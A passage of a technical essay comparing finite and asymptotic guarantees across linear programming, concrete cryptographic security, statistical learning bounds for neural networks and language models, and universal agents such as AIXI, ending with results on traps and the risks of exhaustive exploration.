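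Linear programming is a better case for the optimist. It finds the best value of a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the *ellipsoid method* solves such problems in polynomial time. The method encloses the solution in a high-dimensional ellipsoid, then replaces that ellipsoid with a slightly smaller one at each step. With d variables, each step multiplies the volume by about e^(−1/(2d)), so gaining one decimal digit in every direction takes about 4.6d² steps. For 1,000 variables that is 4.6 million steps, each of which updates a million numbers. The method is about as slow on ordinary problems as on the worst ones.

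In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a faster polynomial method, which moves through the interior of the region that the constraints allow. The *interior-point methods* developed from it typically finish in a few dozen steps, and commercial software relies on them. Here a polynomial bound came first, and a practical method followed within five years. It is less clear how much the bound helped lead to the method, because interior-point methods are closely related to techniques that engineers already used in the 1960s.

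### The simplex method and smoothed analysis

Meanwhile, most users kept using the simplex method, which George Dantzig had devised in 1947. It walks along the edges of the allowed region from corner to corner, improving the value at each step. Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that one standard version can visit all 2ᵈ corners of a distorted cube in a problem with d variables. With 50 variables, that is about 10¹⁵ corners. But on problems from business and engineering, the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints. A reader who knew only the asymptotic worst cases would have chosen the ellipsoid method, which is usually slower on such problems.

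Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation in 2001, called *smoothed analysis*. An adversary picks a linear program, and then every number in it receives a small random error with standard deviation σ, relative to the size of the data. The smoothed running time is the largest expected number of steps the adversary can force in this way. It lies between the worst case (σ = 0) and an average over purely random problems. Spielman and Teng proved that it is polynomial for a version of the simplex method. The bad examples therefore depend on exact numbers, and measurement error in real data would be enough to stop them being slow.

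Spielman and Teng's bound on the simplex method's expected number of steps was of the order of σ^(−30)·d⁵⁵·n⁸⁶ for d variables, n constraints and random perturbations of size σ. With σ = 0.01, d = 100 and n = 1,000, this comes to 10⁴²⁸. The feasible region has at most about 6 × 10¹³⁹ corners, because each is fixed by a choice of 100 constraints from the 1,000. The simplex method need never visit a corner twice, so the bound was vacuous at this size.

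Others then reduced the exponents. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025), by Eleonore Bach and Sophie Huiberts, proves a bound of σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4), again up to a constant. For the same example, this is about 90 million steps. The paper also proves that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on σ, because in some disturbed problems the number of steps between corners grows about that fast as σ shrinks. The first polynomial bound in this line of work looked absurdly large for problems of any real size, while its successor 24 years later rules out a wide range of step counts, as the optimist would expect. Still, 90 million is well above the number of steps that users see.

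The model itself is also open to doubt. In most real linear programs, nearly all the coefficients are exactly zero because each constraint involves only a few variables, and random errors would make every zero nonzero. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025) instead bases its assumptions on how real software works. It derives a polynomial running time by assuming that inputs are well scaled and that the software tolerates small violations of the constraints.

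### Why cryptographers wanted numbers

In the 1980s cryptographers defined security by a limit. A scheme was secure if the success probability of every polynomial-time attacker eventually fell below 1/nᵏ, for every k, as the key length n grew. This definition guarantees nothing about any particular key length. A scheme can meet it even if an attacker succeeds every time against keys of up to 10,000 bits. The definition also doesn't apply to a cipher with a fixed key length. DES, the American standard from 1977, had a 56-bit key, so trying all 2⁵⁶ keys counts as constant time.

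Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed *concrete security* in the 1990s. Their theorems give a formula for the upper bound on an attacker's probability of success, based on the attacker's running time and the number q of encrypted messages or blocks the attacker sees. For example, a common way of encrypting long messages cuts them into blocks of b bits and leaks information whenever two encrypted blocks are identical. After q blocks, this happens with a probability of at most about q²/2^(b+1). With 64-bit blocks and q = 2³², or 34 gigabytes, the bound is 50%. With 128-bit blocks and the same q, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. An asymptotic proof, in which b grows, does not distinguish between these two block sizes. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used identical encrypted blocks to recover a login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of traffic encrypted in 64-bit blocks.

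Concrete security also changed how cryptographers read their proofs. A security proof usually shows that anyone who breaks the scheme could solve a problem believed to be hard. For one type of digital signature based on RSA, the original proof turned a forger into a solver of the RSA problem, but divided the chance of success by the number of times the forger evaluates a public function. An attacker might do that 2⁶⁰ times. If breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes 2¹¹² steps, as is commonly estimated, the proof guarantees only that a forgery takes at least 2⁵² steps, which a single fast processor could complete in about two months. An asymptotic theorem doesn't show this loss because it is polynomial. In 2000, Jean-Sébastien Coron reduced the loss to roughly the number of signatures issued. With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee rises to 2⁸² steps for the same scheme and key.

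Fixed sizes bring back the problem of the lookup table. The hash function SHA-256 turns any file into 256 bits, so some pairs of different files must have the same hash. A very short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, so the claim that no fast program can find one is false. Users are protected because nobody knows that program. Rogaway suggested in 2006 that theorems should therefore give an explicit recipe for turning any attack on a scheme into a pair of files with the same hash, so that anyone who knew an attack could also produce a pair.

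## How much data a learning guarantee needs

Learning theorists have long proved the kind of concrete theorems that Bellare and Rogaway wanted for cryptography. Many give a number of examples that is enough for a chosen accuracy and confidence, with no unknown constants. Whether anyone can collect that many depends mainly on how many rules the learner can choose from.

### A bound for a finite list of rules

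Suppose a program has to learn to recognise spam. It has a finite list H of candidate rules, or *hypotheses*, and one of them is always right. The program sees m correctly labelled emails, which come independently from a single source, and picks any hypothesis that labels them all correctly. It could pick a poor hypothesis that did so by luck.

Consider a hypothesis that mislabels more than a share ε of the emails from this source. It gets m emails right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). If |H| is the number of hypotheses, the probability that at least one poor hypothesis gets all m emails right is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

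m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With that many examples, the program's choice has an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is uniform because the same m works for every source of emails for which the list contains a perfect hypothesis.

Suppose the hypotheses are all programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, but the bound uses only the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 693. About 14,000 examples are therefore enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes 184 more examples.

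If the hypotheses are all settings of a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the logarithm of their number is about 1.1 × 10¹⁰, and the formula requires about 2 × 10¹¹ examples for the same accuracy and confidence. With 50,000 examples, its upper bound on the error rate is 22 million per cent, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

If no hypothesis is perfect, the same argument with Hoeffding's inequality gives m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ))/(2ε²). With this many examples, every hypothesis's observed error rate is within ε of its true error rate, with probability at least 1 − δ. For the 1,000-bit programs, that takes about 140,000 examples, ten times as many as before.

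### Infinitely many rules

Suppose a learner has to find the income above which a bank approves loans. Infinitely many thresholds are possible, so the finite-class bound does not apply. But on 1,000 applicants with different incomes, these thresholds produce only 1,001 different patterns of decisions. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed that bounds can depend on the number of such patterns instead of the number of hypotheses.

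Thresholds are simple enough that we can directly calculate how many examples are enough. A threshold that fits all the examples can have an error rate above ε only if at least one of two income ranges contains no examples: the range just above the true threshold that contains a share ε of applicants, or the corresponding range just below it. With m examples, the probability of this is at most 2e^(−εm), so 106 examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence.

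*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defines the *VC dimension* of a class of hypotheses as the largest number of inputs to which the class can give every possible pattern of labels. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides have VC dimension 3, and a standard formula from 1989 gives about 3,900 examples for the same accuracy and confidence. A class with VC dimension 10 can produce at most about 2 × 10²⁴ of the 10³⁰¹ possible patterns on 1,000 inputs.

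By the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, when labels are yes-or-no, one sample size can be enough for every source exactly when the hypothesis class has finite VC dimension. A learner then succeeds by picking any hypothesis with the fewest errors on the examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the rate for classes that contain a perfect hypothesis. If the VC dimension is d, the best achievable error after n examples, in the worst case over sources, is d/n up to a constant factor. If the VC dimension is infinite, the worst-case error does not tend to zero.

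A class's VC dimension can exceed its number of adjustable parameters. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* mentions classes with one parameter and infinite VC dimension. One example labels x positive whenever sin(ax) is above zero. For any number of suitably chosen inputs, some value of a produces each possible pattern of labels. Storing a in 16 bits would cap the VC dimension at 16, because 16 bits allow only 65,536 hypotheses, while 17 inputs have 131,072 possible patterns.

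### Why the order of the classes matters

A small class may contain no good hypothesis, while a large one may need too many examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this tradeoff with *structural risk minimization*. The learner has a list of classes, usually ordered from simple to complex, and picks the hypothesis with the lowest upper bound on its true error. *Learning Theory and Support Vector Machines* (2019) explains that this bound combines the observed error with the capacity of the class.

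To make all the bounds hold at once, we divide the permitted failure probability δ among the classes. If class k gets a share s of δ, the number of examples needed for a perfect hypothesis in that class rises by ln(1/s)/ε. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so classes far down the list must get small shares. The table gives the number of extra examples for ε = 0.05 under two ways of dividing δ.

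| Place of the right class | Each share half the previous one | Shares of 1/(k(k + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 14 | 14 |
| 10th | 139 | 94 |
| 1,000th | 13,863 | 276 |
| 1,000,000th | 13.9 million | 553 |

The order of the list makes no difference in the limit. The right class has a fixed place in the list, so its extra term is a constant, and a constant divided by the number of examples approaches zero as that number grows. At a finite sample size, though, a poor order can add millions to the number of examples needed. The waiting time is pointwise, as in the search through the fractions, but at every sample size the learner can calculate a valid error bound for the hypothesis it has chosen, which many limit theorems don't make possible.

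One can also rank individual hypotheses instead of classes by giving each a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) starts from the standard result for this case. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true error exceeds the observed error on m examples by at most √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

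This bound can be vacuous even when somebody only chooses a prompt for a language model. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that there are so many possible prompts that a bound treating them all alike fails on small samples. If all prompts are equally likely, a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has ln(1/P) = 1,082. At 99% confidence, the allowance is then 165 percentage points with 200 examples and 52 with 2,000. If the prior instead comes from a language model that gives the prompt's tokens a typical probability of 5%, ln(1/P) is only about 300, and the allowance with 2,000 examples falls to 28 points. But a prompt that looks like random characters would have a larger allowance under this prior than under the uniform one.

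### Learners that converge for every source

Some learners converge without any list of classes. A *nearest-neighbour rule* labels a new input by a majority vote of the k most similar examples. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that if k grows with the number of examples n, but more slowly than n (as the square root of n does), the rule's error rate approaches the lowest that any rule could achieve, whatever the source of the examples. Statisticians call this property *universal consistency*.

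Luc Devroye showed in the 1980s that no rate holds for all sources. Bousquet and colleagues cite a version that covers any learner and any sequence of error rates that tends to zero, however slowly. For each such pair, there is a source that has a perfect rule, but the learner's expected error on it is at least as large as the sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

As a sketch of the proof, suppose an eighth of all inputs are spread evenly over 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities, with each one's correct label fixed by a coin toss. Almost none of these possibilities will ever appear in a sample, so the learner has to guess their labels and gets half of them wrong on average. Its expected error stays above about 6% until the sample size approaches 10¹⁰⁰, although it tends to zero in the limit. Spreading a further sixteenth of the inputs over even more possibilities, and so on, makes the error fall as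 slowly as one likes.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems of 1996 concern the average over all possible labellings. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Suppose each set is labelled "yes" or "no", and a learner has seen the correct labels for 1,000 of them. There are about 16.8 million ways to label the other 24, and exactly half of these give any particular one of the 24 a "yes". Averaged over all these labellings, every learner therefore gets half of the 24 right. *Machine learning & artificial intelligence in the quantum domain* (2017) concludes that all learning must rely on some prior assumptions.

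The finite-class bound assumes that the list contains a good hypothesis. Stone's theorem assumes much less, but it gives no convergence rate. The theorem also covers the case of 1,024 possible inputs, where the nearest-neighbour rule's training data eventually includes every input many times.

### Only three rates

A uniform bound allows the worst source to change with the sample size, as the worst true mean did for Hodges' estimator. Bousquet and colleagues consider this too pessimistic, since people usually have one source and collect more data from it. They ask how fast the error can fall for each source separately, with constants that may depend on the source, when the class contains hypotheses with errors as close to zero as one likes. Apart from some trivial classes, there are only three possibilities:

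- *Exponential.* If incomes are in whole dollars, the learner makes no more errors once it has seen applicants on both sides of the threshold with the closest incomes that occur. The chance that it has not yet seen them falls exponentially.
- *Linear.* If incomes can be any real number, a gap may always remain between the highest rejected income and the lowest approved one. The error then falls like 1/n, and for every learner there is a source on which it falls no faster.
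- *Arbitrarily slow.* This applies to the class of all rules, as in Devroye's theorem.

Which rate applies depends on who can win a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent presents inputs one at a time, and the learner chooses a label for each, trying to reach a combination that no hypothesis in the class fits. If the learner can always do this eventually, the rate is exponential. Otherwise, they play a second game, in which the opponent presents one input in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on. The rate is linear if the learner can win this game and arbitrarily slow if it cannot. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three rates to problems with more than two labels, as long as the number of labels is bounded.

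An exponential rate alone does not tell a user how much data is enough, because its constants depend on the unknown source. Every finite class has an exponential rate, since the probability that some imperfect hypothesis fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is now the smallest error rate above zero in the class. For the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, this bound falls below 1% after about 7,000 examples if ε is 10%, and after about seven million if ε is 0.01%. A user who does not know ε cannot tell which number applies. The uniform bound still guarantees an error rate of at most 5% after 14,000 examples in both cases.

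In other cases the uniform bound fails. Suppose inputs come in separate groups of one, two, three and so on, and each hypothesis labels some inputs in a single group positive and everything else negative. The VC dimension is infinite, because a group of k inputs can have every pattern of labels, so no sample size is enough for all sources. Yet Bousquet and colleagues show that the class can be learned at an exponential rate. No one can guarantee in advance how many examples the learner will need before it sees a positive one. But once it has seen a positive example from the group of 20, for instance, only 2¹⁹ hypotheses are left, and by the finite-class bound about 360 further examples are enough for 5% error with 99% confidence.

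### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 photographs in ten categories after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still learned the random label of every training photograph, but they did no better than chance on new photographs. When trained on the correct labels, the same kind of network also fitted the training set perfectly, but it classified most new photographs correctly.

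This result rules out a family of explanations for why networks work. A bound that depends only on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error has the same value in both experiments. With random labels it must allow an error rate of 90%, so it cannot guarantee a lower rate with the correct labels.

Other finite bounds use properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, but these can still be too loose to be useful. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated one such bound for a network that reads handwritten digits and another that classifies photographs. The networks had test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%, while the bounds were about 3 × 10⁸% and 4 × 10²¹%.

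Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples in 2017. They used a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which applies to a probability distribution over networks. One chooses a first distribution without looking at the data and a second one after training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true error under the second is at most its average training error plus

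√((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)),

in the form that Bazinet and colleagues give. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a KL of 5,000 adds 22 percentage points and a KL of 500 adds seven. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. If small random changes to the weights hardly affect a network's performance, the second distribution can be broad, which keeps KL low.

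Dziugaite and Roy's networks classified handwritten digits as low or high. Their error bounds were between about 16% and 22%, while the test errors were about 3%. For a network that had learned random labels, the bound exceeded 100%, so it correctly guaranteed nothing. However, the guarantee covered *stochastic* networks, which draw their weights at random from the second distribution, not the single network that ordinary training produces.

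### Bounds for language models

The simple bound for a billion weights looks less hopeless for language models, because developers train them on so much text. A common rule is about 20 tokens per weight. Finzi and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, but had to leave out the largest. They measured the loss as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next.

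Finzi and colleagues give an example in which the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and each weight is rounded to three bits. The training loss is around 2, and the expected loss is at most about 1.8 higher. A loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among 45. Random guessing would give a loss of about 11, well above this bound. But the bound applies to redrawing each next token while the text before it stays the same. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly cover whole new texts or the quality of what the model writes.

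*Requential Coding* (2026) uses a better method of compressing models, based on training data that a model itself generates. For a model with 247 million weights and 20 training tokens per weight, this method reduces the guaranteed gap to 0.26 on the same logarithmic scale.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights, on tasks where a program can check the answer. They first trained a version with a large update to the weights, then trained a second version to imitate the first with an update of only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The hypotheses in their bound are the possible updates, because the original model was fixed beforehand.

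The update for mathematics is 7,726 bits long and was trained on 456,285 problems. By their formula, the model's accuracy on new problems is, with 95% confidence, at most about 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy. For database queries, with 2.5 million examples, the maximum gap is about six points. If the bound had to cover four billion 16-bit weights, the maximum gap in mathematics would be more than 20,000 points. In the four fields they tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy.

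These figures are for the compressed version, which kept 84–97% of the original model's accuracy. They hold only for new problems from the same source as the training problems. The proof also requires that the original model did not depend on those training problems, which is hard to check when the problems are public and the model learned from a large amount of public text.

Most bounds for language models share the first limitation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a guarantee for a model with two-bit weights need not hold for the original. Bazinet and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error of a simpler substitute, then adding a bound on how often the substitute and the original disagree, which they can estimate from unlabelled data. When GPT-2, an early language model, classifies product reviews, this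 method bounds its loss at 0.152. The maximum possible loss is 0.18, and the measured loss is 0.010.

A bound can also be non-vacuous and still nearly useless. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, leave the model unchanged and derive a bound from the number of features active in its internal representations. For the smallest GPT-2, the bound is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing among about 29,000 tokens instead of all 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits compared with 17.97, or about 12,000 tokens instead of 256,000.

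Part of a guarantee's looseness comes from the choice of formula. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) compares several PAC-Bayes formulas for language models acting as judges in safety oversight, and finds that the formulas give measurably different results for the same models.

### Testing on fresh data

For a model that already exists, a test set usually gives a simpler finite bound. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says that "test sets are all that we really have". If somebody sets aside 10,000 examples and tests the finished model on them, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 99% confidence that the true error rate is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured one, regardless of the number of weights or the training method.

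Researchers who work on the other bounds largely agree. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) calls the best PAC-Bayes bounds for networks significantly weaker than estimates from a test set. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter bound for their frozen models, but defend their own bound as an explanation of why the models work. Bazinet and colleagues' tightest results also rely on a test-set bound for the substitute. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for fresh labelled data that does not depend on the size of the update. With 4,096 fresh problems and 64 answers to each, it gives a gap of about 2.4 points, compared with 11 for the mathematics bound based on training data.

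Bounds that depend on the size of the class are still necessary when a developer uses the same data both to choose a model and to assess it. If the developer picks the best of 1,000 models on those 10,000 test examples, the finite-class bound applies with |H| = 1,000, and the margin rises from 1.5 to 2.4 points. Such bounds also help developers decide how much data to collect when they don't yet have a model to test.

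A finite bound is therefore more informative than a limit theorem if its conditions hold and it is tighter, at the user's sample size, than what the user could have assumed without it. The bound for 1,000-bit programs meets this standard at 14,000 examples, but the bound for a billion weights does not at 50,000, where neither kind of theorem limits the current error. The finite bound still shows how much data would be enough to limit it. Stone's theorem doesn't give that figure, but it proves that, for any source, more data will eventually remove the avoidable error of the nearest-neighbour rule. This guarantee doesn't extend to a learner restricted to one class of finite VC dimension, because that class may contain no good hypothesis for the source.

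## What an agent may lose before the limit is reached

A system that acts on the world can make a mistake it never recovers from. A spam filter doesn't face this risk, because it receives the next email whether or not it judged the last one correctly, so a mistake doesn't reduce what it can achieve later. Solomonoff's predictor has a strong finite bound on its errors, but the agent Marcus Hutter built on it can perform badly forever.

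### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor treats every program as a hypothesis about the source of the data and gives a program of ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ). As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability its program assigned to those data. Its forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

Suppose the data are zeros and ones, and the shortest program that computes the source's true probabilities has K bits. Let pₜ be the true probability, given the earlier bits, that bit t is a one, and let qₜ be the predictor's forecast. The expected total of the squared errors (pₜ − qₜ)², over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

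(ln 2 / 2) · K.

The proof starts with the true source's weight in the average, which is at least 2^(−K). The predictor therefore gives any run of data at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. If loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the data, the predictor's total loss exceeds the source's by at most K ln 2. The expected extra loss at each step is at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)², so the expected squared errors add up to at most (K ln 2)/2.

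For K = 1,000 the bound is about 347. A forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of forecasts that are off by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, however long the sequence runs. If the source is deterministic, the predictor gets at most 1,000 bits wrong, by the same halving argument that limited the majority vote of 1,024 forecasters to ten mistakes.

No algorithm can output these forecasts, and the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. A source that produces 10¹⁰⁰ zeros and then only ones has a short program, and with any ordinary programming language the predictor will get the first one wrong. K also depends on the language, or more precisely on the universal machine that runs the programs. If translating from one language to another takes 10,000 bits, K may rise from 1,000 to 11,000 and the bound from 347 to about 3,800. This constant increase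 makes no difference in the limit. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a language may have no programs of m bits or fewer, in which case the bound allows the predictor to get all of the first m bits wrong.

Convergence also holds only with probability 1, which allows exceptions. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik proved that the predictor can fail on a sequence that passes every algorithmic test of randomness for a fair coin, and Saarinen (2025) extends this result to other computable sources in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*. Such sequences have a total probability of zero, so they don't affect the bound on the expected error.

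### AIXI and its choice of prior

In 2000 Hutter combined this predictor with a rule for choosing actions and named the result AIXI. At each step the agent acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI gives every computable environment a weight based on program length, updates the weights as Solomonoff's predictor does, and chooses the actions with the highest expected *value*. Value is a weighted average of future rewards in which later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts 10% less than the one before.

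AIXI, like the predictor, is uncomputable. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. It keeps those with a formal proof that they do not overestimate their own expected reward, and follows the one with the highest estimate. Choosing one action takes on the order of t·2ˡ steps, or about 10³⁰¹ times t if l is 1,000.

A bad choice of language adds a fixed number of errors to the predictor's total. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no such guarantee, using what they call a *dogmatic prior*. The prior can be built around any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. It gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves just as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI then keeps to the policy as long as the policy's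 expected value stays above a small threshold ε. The weight on this environment makes the expected value of deviating less than ε, and following the policy never produces evidence that deviating would be safe.

With ε = 0.01, AIXI abandons the policy only when it expects less than about 1% of the maximum reward from it. Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct one, and the policy gets every third bit right. AIXI will stick to it and earn 1/3 on average, while guessing by coin toss would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with this prior needs only seven extra bits to run any program written for the original machine. Switching to that machine would raise the predictor's bound of 347 by less than three, but it can make AIXI perform badly forever.

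Under an *indifference prior*, every policy has the same expected value for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The universal Turing machine that defines the prior scrambles the agent's actions with m random bits before the environment receives them, so AIXI's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a *Gödel prior* that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

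Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property, even one that does nothing. This is because, if a rival policy ever acts differently, some computable environment gives the original policy a reward of 1 forever after and gives the rival 0.

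AIXI also has the highest average value over all environments when they are weighted by its own prior, but this depends on the weights. If 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where the first action determines whether every later reward is 1 or 0, an AIXI with a different prior may take the wrong first action and have an average value below 0.001 under these weights.

These priors are artificial, and a designer would try to avoid them. Leike and Hutter suggest looking for a natural universal machine, but report that the best-known attempt to define one failed. They also stress that with any universal prior, AIXI's forecasts of the value of its own policy converge to the truth. But AIXI may never learn how well it would have done by acting differently.

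### One choice between two doors

Suppose an agent can go through only one of two doors and cannot come back. Behind one door it receives a reward of 1 every day, and behind the other it receives nothing. It has no way to tell beforehand which is which.

If the agent picks the left door with probability p, its expected regret after T days is (1 − p)T when the left door is the good one and pT when the right door is. The larger of these is at least T/2, so in one of the two environments the agent's expected loss averages at least 1/2 per day, however long it runs. No algorithm can avoid this, however much computing power it has, so no regret bound that grows more slowly than T can cover all environments. A predictor in the same position would see what was behind the door, correct its forecast and lose almost nothing.

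Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses an equivalent example to define a *trap*, a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time. She describes two common ways of excluding traps. Some theorists assume that the environment has none, usually by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the environment after each one or compare the agent only with what was still possible when the episode began. Both approaches suit a chess program, but Kosoy considers them unacceptable for surgery or for flying an expensive spacecraft, unless a simulation is good enough to train in.

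Algorithms that rely on these assumptions can be dangerous when the assumptions are false. Many explore by occasionally choosing an action at random. If an agent explores on 1% of its steps, and one of its ten actions is always fatal, exploration has a 0.1% chance of killing it at each step. The agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving 10,000.

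### Doing as well as possible from here

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proposed a goal that traps do not rule out. Let V*(h) be the highest value any policy could achieve after history h, and V(h) the value of the agent's policy.

- An agent has *strong asymptotic optimality* if V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero in every environment of the class.
- It has *weak asymptotic optimality* if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero.

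An agent that makes a serious but recoverable mistake at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can be weakly optimal but not strongly optimal. It makes 1,000 mistakes in its first million steps and never stops making them, but the share of steps with mistakes shrinks over time.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position. After the agent goes through the bad door, no policy can earn anything, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent could walk into a "hell" state and still count as optimal, which they regard as an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

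The definitions are still demanding. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic computable agent is even weakly optimal in all computable environments. For any such agent, there is an environment that computes the agent's next action and gives a reward of 1 for any other action, so the agent always receives 0 when it could have received 1.

They also prove that no such agent, computable or not, is strongly optimal under any computable way of discounting. Suppose "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. It then behaves the same way in a second environment, where a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent keeps earning at most 1/2 when it could have an expected value of at least 3/4. Even weak optimality is impossible under some ways of discounting in which the agent looks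 further ahead as it gets older.

Random exploration avoids the second argument. If an agent chooses "down" at step t with probability 1/ln t, this probability tends to zero, but runs of "down" of any fixed length still occur infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that explores more when it expects to learn more. Inq achieves strong optimality in all computable environments if its planning horizon is bounded, as with a fixed discount factor.

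AIXI achieves neither form, because it may stop exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can fix this. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one.

### Why exploring everything is dangerous

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this much exploration has a downside. They assume that the agent never reaches a position where it can expect nearly maximal rewards from then on (the No Heaven Assumption). Under this assumption, with probability 1, every event either happens to a strongly optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible if, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities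 to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

The event they have in mind is the agent's own destruction. They call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring that about, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer do anything fatal would have lost most of its ordinary abilities.

The proof first shows that a strongly optimal agent must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose the agent tried one only five times, despite endless opportunities. There is a computable environment that is identical to the real one until the sixth try, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. The agent could not tell the two environments apart, so in the second it would never make the sixth try and would fail to be optimal.

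If each try of a course of action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a million tries and a two-in-a-billion chance of surviving 20 million. The chance of survival approaches zero as the number of tries grows without bound.

A similar result holds for weakly optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from childhood, when one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, so he could not rule out that he was missing a great opportunity, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out.

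The theorem is itself only asymptotic, so an agent could meet its conditions and still run safely for a billion years. "Incapacitated" also covers harmless cases, such as a chess program that never had a way to destroy itself. But the proof identifies a cause that operates at finite times, because the agent must repeatedly take actions it has good reason to think fatal. Leike and Hutter had made the same complaint about BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that must take exploratory actions even when it calculates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful.

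A faster rate of convergence would not help, because the agent would only try everything sooner. The aim itself is flawed, and a proof that some agent can achieve it is not a reason to want such an agent.

An agent can also lose reward by exploring less. In another of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action always giving 0, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, better than the 0.5 from never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 rises to 102/103. A further try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring for good. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent gets only half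 the available reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues still think that stopping is reasonable when exploration can be fatal.

### A learner in a sealed room

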